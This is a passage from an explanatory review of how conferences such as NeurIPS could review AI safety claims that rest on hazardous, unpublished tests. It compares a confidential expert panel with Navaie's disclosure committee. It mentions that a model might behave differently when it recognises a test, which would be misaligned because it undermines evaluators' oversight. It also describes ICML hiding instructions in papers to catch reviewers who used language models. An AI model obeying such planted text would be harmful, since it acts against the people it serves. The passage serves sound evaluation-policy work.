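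Artifact committees have more time, but they check something narrower. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that at most venues these committees start work after acceptance, and that their basic badges certify that the code can produce results, not that it produced the numbers in the paper. An author could submit working code and report figures from a more favourable run. For a hidden test, rerunning the full evaluation, as USENIX allows, is a much stronger check than only confirming that the scoring script works.

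A written description is often not enough to repeat an experiment. Pineau and colleagues cite an attempt to replicate 255 machine learning papers, in which 85% of results held up when the original authors helped but only 4% when they did not reply. Authors who expect their results to hold up may be more willing to help, so the gap probably overstates the effect of their help. It still suggests that papers leave out important details, and deliberately withholding elicitation details adds to these accidental omissions.

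Conference rules do little to fill gaps in expertise. NeurIPS asks reviewers who do not feel qualified to assess a paper to tell their area chair, who may reassign it (*Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines*, 2026). This works only if reviewers recognise the gaps in their own knowledge and the area chair can find someone better qualified. NeurIPS also forbids sub-reviewers, so a machine learning researcher cannot pass the virology to a colleague who understands it. Reviewers do not have to read supplementary material, so elicitation details placed there may go unchecked.

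Probably few reviewers at machine learning conferences could judge a question on virology or exploit development, though there seems to be no published count. Reviewers trained in machine learning are well equipped to check arithmetic, sampling error and some of the elicitation. They are much less able to check whether test items are correct and measure the hazard, even if they receive the full test.

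Independent checks outside peer review also appear to be rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) coded ten papers on AI alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) as a pilot for a larger study. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim, though nine included some substantive discussion of their limitations.

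Navaie's pilot found no cases of independent verification in ten papers, which puts the 95% upper bound on the true share at 27.8%. He concludes that independent verification cannot be common. That is reasonable if "common" means most papers, but the pilot is compatible with a rate of one in four. A second coder would make the result more convincing, because Navaie coded all the papers himself and uses the result to support his proposed code of research practice. The full study, with at least 30 papers and two coders, is under way.

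The pilot also can't fully show whether anybody checked the work, because a paper can cite only verification done before it appeared, and other researchers usually replicate a result afterwards. Later replication can make up for some of what the pilot found missing when a test is public, but outsiders can attempt a hidden test only if the authors or a custodian give them access. Three of the ten papers were on red-teaming or safety evaluation, the category closest to dangerous-capability tests, and the other seven were on training methods, interpretability and robustness.

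## Proposals for confidential review and narrower claims

Two papers from 2026 propose ways to handle research whose evidence cannot be public. A position paper written in May for NeurIPS calls for a small confidential panel of vetted experts to inspect the withheld material and report publicly on whether it is adequate. In July, Navaie proposed a code of research practice that sets out who may decide to withhold material and how others can challenge the decision.

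### The argument for a confidential panel

The position paper covers frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and defines a safety claim as a published assertion that such a model is below a threshold of concern, adequately mitigated or suitable for release. Such claims usually mix descriptive statements about what happened in a test, such as "The model failed 90% of the questions", with normative statements that also judge how much danger is acceptable, such as "The model is safe enough to release". Reading every question allows a panel to confirm the descriptive statements but gives it no special authority over the normative ones. The position paper accepts this limit, proposing that NeurIPS vouch for the state of the evidence but not certify that a model is safe.

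The position paper starts from the premise that laboratories submit their most significant technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that a company report lacks, and that regulators treat reviewed findings differently from unreviewed ones. This is plausible, but many of the most important claims appear in system cards, which no venue reviews. The premise and the proposal therefore apply only to authors who want a venue's approval.

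The position paper argues that a claim with that authority needs evidence that others can check. It describes an "evidential inversion", in which the most consequential safety claims are often the least reproducible. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* partly supports this. It audited 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and found that only 21% were directly verifiable from the information released with them. The sample covers performance and reliability as well as safety, so the overall figure does not show that safety claims are harder to check than others.

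Few people dispute the position paper's next premise, that some of the evidence is too dangerous to publish. The paper concludes that a venue should either have qualified people inspect such evidence in confidence or make the authors narrow the claim to what the accessible evidence supports. It notes that ethics boards already read patient records, cleared reviewers assess classified research, and computer emergency teams examine exploits before public disclosure.

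The conclusion goes a little further than the premises, which show that someone qualified should examine the evidence but not that a conference should arrange it. Brundage et al. (2026) address the same problem, that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge developers' safety claims, but favour third-party audits of the companies. The position paper replies that audits are slow, examine particular systems and do not change what authors must disclose in a paper. These objections are fair, but a conference could also ask authors for an auditor's signed statement, as the STREAM standard allows, instead of convening its own panel.

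### Claim inventory, tiers and sanctions

The position paper proposes adding five questions to the NeurIPS checklist. Authors first say whether their paper makes a frontier safety claim, and can skip the remaining questions if it doesn't. If it does, they must complete a claim inventory, which lists each safety claim with its disclosure tier and the reason for choosing that tier. They also say whether they have supplied the prompts, scoring rules and model version, and whether every number has a confidence interval.

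Each claim also needs a scope statement. In it, the authors name the model version they tested, state whether they tested it offline or in live use, list which parts of the process (such as elicitation, scoring and monitoring) were in place, and describe the remaining uncertainty.

Taken literally, the definition of a safety claim excludes papers reporting that models are good at something dangerous, such as the Virology Capabilities Test paper. Its authors could truthfully answer no to the opening question. The position paper elsewhere gives priority to claims about crossing a risk threshold, so the definition is probably meant to include findings of danger, but the checklist would have to make that explicit.

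| Tier | When it applies | What happens | Label on the accepted paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release creates no misuse risk | Ordinary review | Publicly Reproducible |
| Controlled | Release is too risky, but a qualified panel can see the material | The panel inspects it | Confidentially Reviewed |
| Claim-restricted | Not even a panel can see the material | The authors weaken the claim | Restricted Claim |

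The labels are modelled on ACM's artifact badges. The panel would have five to seven members on fixed three-year terms and would handle at most five papers per cycle during its pilot. Members would come from universities and national AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models. An appendix adds independent evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Members would have to step aside if they had written a paper with the submitting authors in the past five years or taken money from the authors' organisation in the past two.

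An outside host, such as a safety institute, would keep the material in a secure environment that logs access and forbids local copies. The panel would meet twice during the review period and write an adequacy statement of 200 to 500 words, which would appear in the published paper. Ordinary reviewers would still judge the scientific contribution. If the withheld material is not hazardous but, for example, proprietary, one suitable reviewer could sign the statement alone.

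The position paper gives two accounts of who reads the material. In its appendix on governance, the NeurIPS panel inspects the material itself, but in its appendix on infrastructure, the host's own reviewers write the statement and the panel checks it for consistency. The difference matters for a biological test because the academics on the panel would come from machine learning, AI safety or measurement theory. Unless a safety institute happened to send a biologist, the panel would depend on the host for any knowledge of virology.

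Under the position paper's proposal, authors who justify a tier poorly have to revise. If they refuse to move a claim to a lower tier, the area chair's summary treats the claim as weaker and the paper carries the Restricted Claim label. Authors who request confidential review without a good-faith reason face desk rejection. The proposal does not specify whether authors who refuse a lower tier would also have to reword their title and abstract, which are the parts most people read.

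NeurIPS would introduce the checklist in the first year, the panel in the second, and labels and sanctions in the third. ICML and ICLR would then be invited to join.

### A synthetic CBRN paper

The position paper illustrates the tiers with an invented paper on CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks. Its title announces that refusal training reduces a model's CBRN uplift, the extra help it gives to someone planning harm, to below a critical threshold. The inventory lists these claims:

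- On a private set of 2,400 prompts, the trained model does not exceed the threshold for medium uplift.
- On a public set of CBRN prompts, training raised the refusal rate from 71% to 94%. (The example says "reduces", evidently a slip.)
- During 90 days of monitoring in live use, no incident seemed to escalate.

The result on public prompts goes into the public tier because anyone can repeat it. The monitoring result is claim-restricted, which means it stays in the paper as context, but the authors may not use it to justify a release.

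The authors submit the result on the private prompts to the panel because publishing the prompts could help an attacker. They also give the panel the prompts, the scoring rules, the score for each prompt, the reason for the threshold and access to the model. The panel finds the claim "adequately supported within the stated scope" and adds caveats. The AI model that marked the responses disagreed with most human markers on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample. The testers gave the model no agent tools and did not check whether it behaved differently because it recognised a test.

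Those caveats are useful. An 8% error rate would put the marks on about 190 of the 2,400 prompts in doubt, and sampling error alone widens that range to between 100 and 280. Errors on that scale could push the model over the threshold if it came close enough, but the published excerpt of the statement does not include how close it came. The lack of agent tools is more serious, because a claim that a model lacks a capability is only as strong as the attempt to elicit it. A stricter panel might have called the same evidence inadequate, and the example gives little guidance on how much evidence is enough.

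The example also shows that a paper can mislead even when every listed claim passes review. The testers had relaxed the model's refusals before running the private prompts, so that result provides little evidence about the effect of refusal training. None of the listed claims compares uplift before and after training. The title is therefore unsupported, even though the panel approved the main claim. To prevent this, an inventory would have to cover the title and abstract too.

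The position paper's budget is 40 to 60 hours of panel time per submission, or roughly six to twelve hours per member. If the members divided up the 2,400 prompts and did nothing else, they would have at most a minute and a half per prompt. They would have to review a random sample instead, which can still give a useful upper bound on the share of flawed items.

If the company refused to show the panel anything, the claim about the private prompts would become claim-restricted as well. The authors could still write that the model scored below their own threshold on an internal test no outsider has examined, but not conclude that its uplift is below the critical level.

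### Navaie's committee and public log

Navaie sets out a disclosure ladder with four levels: full publication, publication with redactions, controlled access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. Under delayed release, authors announce the restriction immediately and publish the material once the risk falls or defences exist.

Navaie's proposal requires a committee to approve each restriction. The committee must include at least the study's principal investigator, an independent safety reviewer and an outside subject expert. At a company, the internal safety team can replace the outside expert if the knowledge is proprietary, but any claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk still needs a named external reviewer. Claims that will be used to justify deployment require a standing body with recorded minutes, similar to a research ethics board.

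The committee fills in a form that records who could misuse the material and how, and how likely and serious the harm would be. The form also records whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, which level applies, and when to review the decision. A missing answer is a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log then shows the level, the kinds of material withheld, the review date and the names of the members who signed.

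Nothing becomes public automatically when the review date passes. Somebody has to reconsider the restriction or contest it. Outsiders can challenge the restriction, the choice of committee members or a restriction that has outlived its date, and a challenge leads to a second review. At least half of the new committee must not have taken part in the original decision. A committee of three, the minimum size, could still include the principal investigator, who has an interest in the outcome.

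| | Position paper | Navaie |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the group | Does the withheld evidence support the claim? | Is it right to withhold the evidence? |
| Who sits on it | Five to seven people without ties to the authors | At least three people, including the principal investigator |
| Names of members | The panel signs by role | Members sign by name |
| Public record | An adequacy statement and a label | A log entry with a review date |
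| Who can appeal | The authors | Anyone |

The two schemes fit together fairly well. Navaie's committee judges only the danger of release, so it could approve a restriction on a test full of wrong answers. He addresses the quality of the evidence separately by requiring an independent check of important claims, and suggests that venues choose some of these claims by lottery. A lottery suits hazardous tests because any author might be checked, but outsiders read only a few of the tests.

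Navaie also wants authors to publish hashes of their key files. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file. He proposes this for material that authors release, but it would work for a hidden test too. An author could publish the test's hash at submission without revealing the questions, and a checker could later use it to confirm that she had received the same test.

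The evidence for Navaie's code is thin so far. He scored eight alignment papers against its principles, and a second coder agreed with him on 83% of the 24 scores they had in common. This suggests people can apply the scoring rules consistently, but it does not test the committee, the log or the appeal. He also writes in his summary that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but his table shows zero only for the two red-teaming papers and between 0.75 and 1 out of 2 for the others.

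### Adoption so far

No venue appears to have adopted or piloted either scheme. Navaie lists four stages of validation, the last of which is a trial with a venue, funder or laboratory. He wants readers to treat the code as "a well-specified proposal" until the later stages are complete. The position paper's pilot would begin in the second year after NeurIPS agreed to the plan. The closest working arrangement is at USENIX Security, whose artifact committee can examine material authors will not publish.

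In 2026, the NeurIPS organisers announced in their *Call for Reproducibility Papers* that they would experiment with making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, a long-running venue for studies that repeat published work, an official track. This gives replicators a place to publish but no access to a hidden test.

The position paper argues in an appendix that it suits the NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers. There seems to be no public record of whether the conference accepted it. NeurIPS chose 40 of 496 eligible papers (about 8%) in 2025, the track's first year, and counted 969 submissions in 2026. NeurIPS wants papers in this track to "create opportunities for discussion", and accepting one that argues for a rule would not commit the conference to follow it.

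### More readers and their chatbots

Showing hazardous test items to reviewers is itself a disclosure. A panel of seven is no smaller than the group of reviewers and chairs who handle an ordinary paper, and the host's staff may also see the material. The arrangement is better because the host controls access and knows who opened which file. However, a standing panel also concentrates the risk. At five papers a year, a member could read 15 hazardous tests over a full term, which would make her a tempting target for anyone who wanted them.

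Reviewers may also paste material into a language model. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, studied this at ICML 2026, where the organisers assigned each reviewer to one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 165 of 732 reviewers under the ban (22.5%) said they had used one anyway. Many blamed their workload or were unsure what was allowed.

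The organisers had also hidden instructions in each paper under the ban, telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its output. They flagged about 1.5% of roughly 53,000 reviews this way and desk-rejected 497 papers by the offending reviewers.

Neither number measures how often reviewers would expose a confidential test. The survey included people who only polished their own sentences and left out those the organisers had caught. The hidden phrases detect only reviewers who uploaded the paper and copied the output into their review. If four reviewers each broke the ban independently, the chance of at least one breach would be about 6% at the lower rate and 64% at the higher one. The true figure for hazardous material is probably in between, and even 6% is high for a test that will stay dangerous for decades.

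A ban on language models still has some effect. Among reviewers whom the organisers assigned at random, AI-detection software classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the looser policy. Papers got almost the same scores and acceptance rates under both policies. A venue could therefore forbid reviewers to use language models on papers with hazardous supplements without much loss, but it could not rely on them all to comply.

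A secure environment makes copying harder, although a panel member can still retype a question or photograph the screen. Some survey respondents suggested that conferences provide a vetted language model that logs its use. Running such a model inside the secure environment would remove much of the temptation to use one outside.

### Anonymous reviewers and vetted readers

Peer review hides reviewers' identities from authors, but someone has to know who the reviewers are to vet them. The shared reviewer login that NeurIPS suggests for gated data protects anonymity but weakens vetting. If a test leaked, the access log would show a single user, so nobody could tell which reviewer had downloaded it.

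The position paper proposes giving each party only part of the information. The host knows who the authors are, while the panel receives a package without names. Ordinary reviewers see neither the authors' names nor the contents of the test. This is better than a shared login because the host can vet panel members and log each one separately.

A panel member who has worked with the authors has to step aside, but she cannot recognise the conflict if their names are removed. The host or the organisers would have to compare her past co-authors with the author list. Removing names also does little to hide who the authors are when the package includes access to a company's newest model, or a test as well known in its field as SecureBio's.

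The conflict is milder in the Evaluations and Datasets track, where NeurIPS lets authors submit under their own names, so only the reviewers' identities need protection.

Navaie, by contrast, names the committee members in the publication so that critics know whom to hold responsible. The anonymous version of a paper would have to omit the names, since a list of outside experts could reveal who wrote it. Publishing them later also shows an attacker who has read the material. The position paper's panel signs by role, which protects its members better but requires readers to trust people they can't identify.

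### Law, liability and qualified experts

Export rules can treat confidential sharing more strictly than publication. US rules generally exempt published research, but showing controlled technical information to a foreign national can count as an export even within the United States. An international panel might therefore need a licence to read material that authors never intend to publish. Most test items probably fall outside these controls, but someone would have to check, as the WMDP team did with its lawyers. Under the position paper's proposal, authors could ask for another host if the law prevents them from sending data to a particular country.

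The position paper leaves most of the legal burden with the hosts, on the grounds that they already handle sensitive material. But NeurIPS would also sign the confidentiality agreements, so it might still be responsible for a leak. The agreements would contain termination clauses tied to the submitted paper's publication or rejection. If the duty of secrecy also ends then, the agreements would suit an embargo on a software flaw but not a lasting hazard such as a virology test.

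Suitable panel members may be hard to find. ICML 2026 had 17,886 reviewers but only 56 ethics reviewers, according to Kim and colleagues, and a panel on biological tests would need much rarer expertise. Conflict-of-interest rules shrink the pool further, because the people who know these tests best have often built them or worked for the developers. The position paper names the Center for AI Safety as a possible host, but that organisation helped to create the Virology Capabilities Test and would have a conflict of interest in reviewing it.

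### Bypass, capture and overclassification

A laboratory that dislikes the rules can publish its results on its own website. The position paper responds that it covers only authors who want the legitimacy of peer review, and that a laboratory's refusal to show its evidence even to a confidential panel helps readers judge the claim. This response is reasonable, but it may overestimate how much a large company values peer review. The undated forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually fail to explain why their test results indicate safety. If that is right, companies already make unexplained safety claims without a reviewer's approval.

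Navaie adds that a laboratory that is alone in accepting costly checks falls behind its competitors. He therefore wants venues to impose the same duties on everyone who submits. The burden might then fall mainly on universities and small non-profits, which need publications more than a large developer does. He recognises that the extra work could favour rich organisations and suggests that funders reserve 5–10% of their safety research budgets for independent checks.

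The companies that the panel reviews could also influence it. To prevent this, the position paper relies on fixed terms, access logs, published reasons and the rules on conflicts. One of its rules is too weak because it lets an evaluation organisation supply panel members as long as no single developer provides most of its funding. A group that received 45% of its income from each of two developers would qualify. A limit on the total share from all developers would close this gap.

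Authors may also overclassify, calling material hazardous when they only want to keep it from competitors. Under the position paper's proposal, reviewers would examine the reason for each tier, and authors who act in bad faith would risk desk rejection. But the proposal also allows harmless proprietary material in the controlled tier, with a single reviewer, so authors with commercial motives may not need to claim a hazard. They could receive the same "Confidentially Reviewed" label as a team protecting a dangerous test. Navaie's ladder also accepts commercial secrecy, but authors must state on his form who could misuse the material, which a company protecting only a trade secret would struggle to answer honestly.

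### Accepting only what the public material supports

A venue could avoid most of these problems by using no panel and accepting only claims that the public material supports. No additional people would read the hazardous items, reviewers would stay anonymous, and the venue would need no secure computers or legal agreements. TMLR already does something similar when it asks authors to narrow a claim. The NeurIPS hold-out rule, which makes the public part of a dataset the main contribution, follows the same idea.

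"Supports" is hard to define. On a strict reading, readers must be able to verify the claim themselves. SecureBio could then describe how it built the Virology Capabilities Test but could not report o3's score, because nobody can recompute the score from public material. By Chaudhury's standard, roughly four in five of the audited claims would need more evidence or different wording.

On a looser reading, authors can report the score as their own measurement and say that no outsider has checked it, but they cannot base a broader conclusion on it. SecureBio could report o3's score on an unpublished test and the virologists' average on subsets of it. It could not claim that o3 is better than the virologists at troubleshooting, because that depends on the quality of questions that readers can't see.

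The looser version works particularly well for normative claims. Authors can delete "safe to release" from a paper without losing any data, and a conference is a poor place to decide on a release. The first year of the position paper's plan comes close to the looser version, because it includes an inventory, a scope statement and a tier but no panel.

The main drawback of requiring narrower claims is that readers cannot tell a careful hidden test from a careless one, because a team that spent a year checking its answers has to use the same cautious wording as a team that checked nothing. A confidential panel can tell the difference if its members understand the subject and have time to look. But if the panel misses a serious flaw, readers are worse off than they would be with a narrow claim, because they will trust the panel's label.

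Narrowing a claim helps least when the paper reports that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The public material may support only the claim that the model failed under the methods tried, and a government or company deciding on a release would still need someone with fuller access to judge the elicitation.
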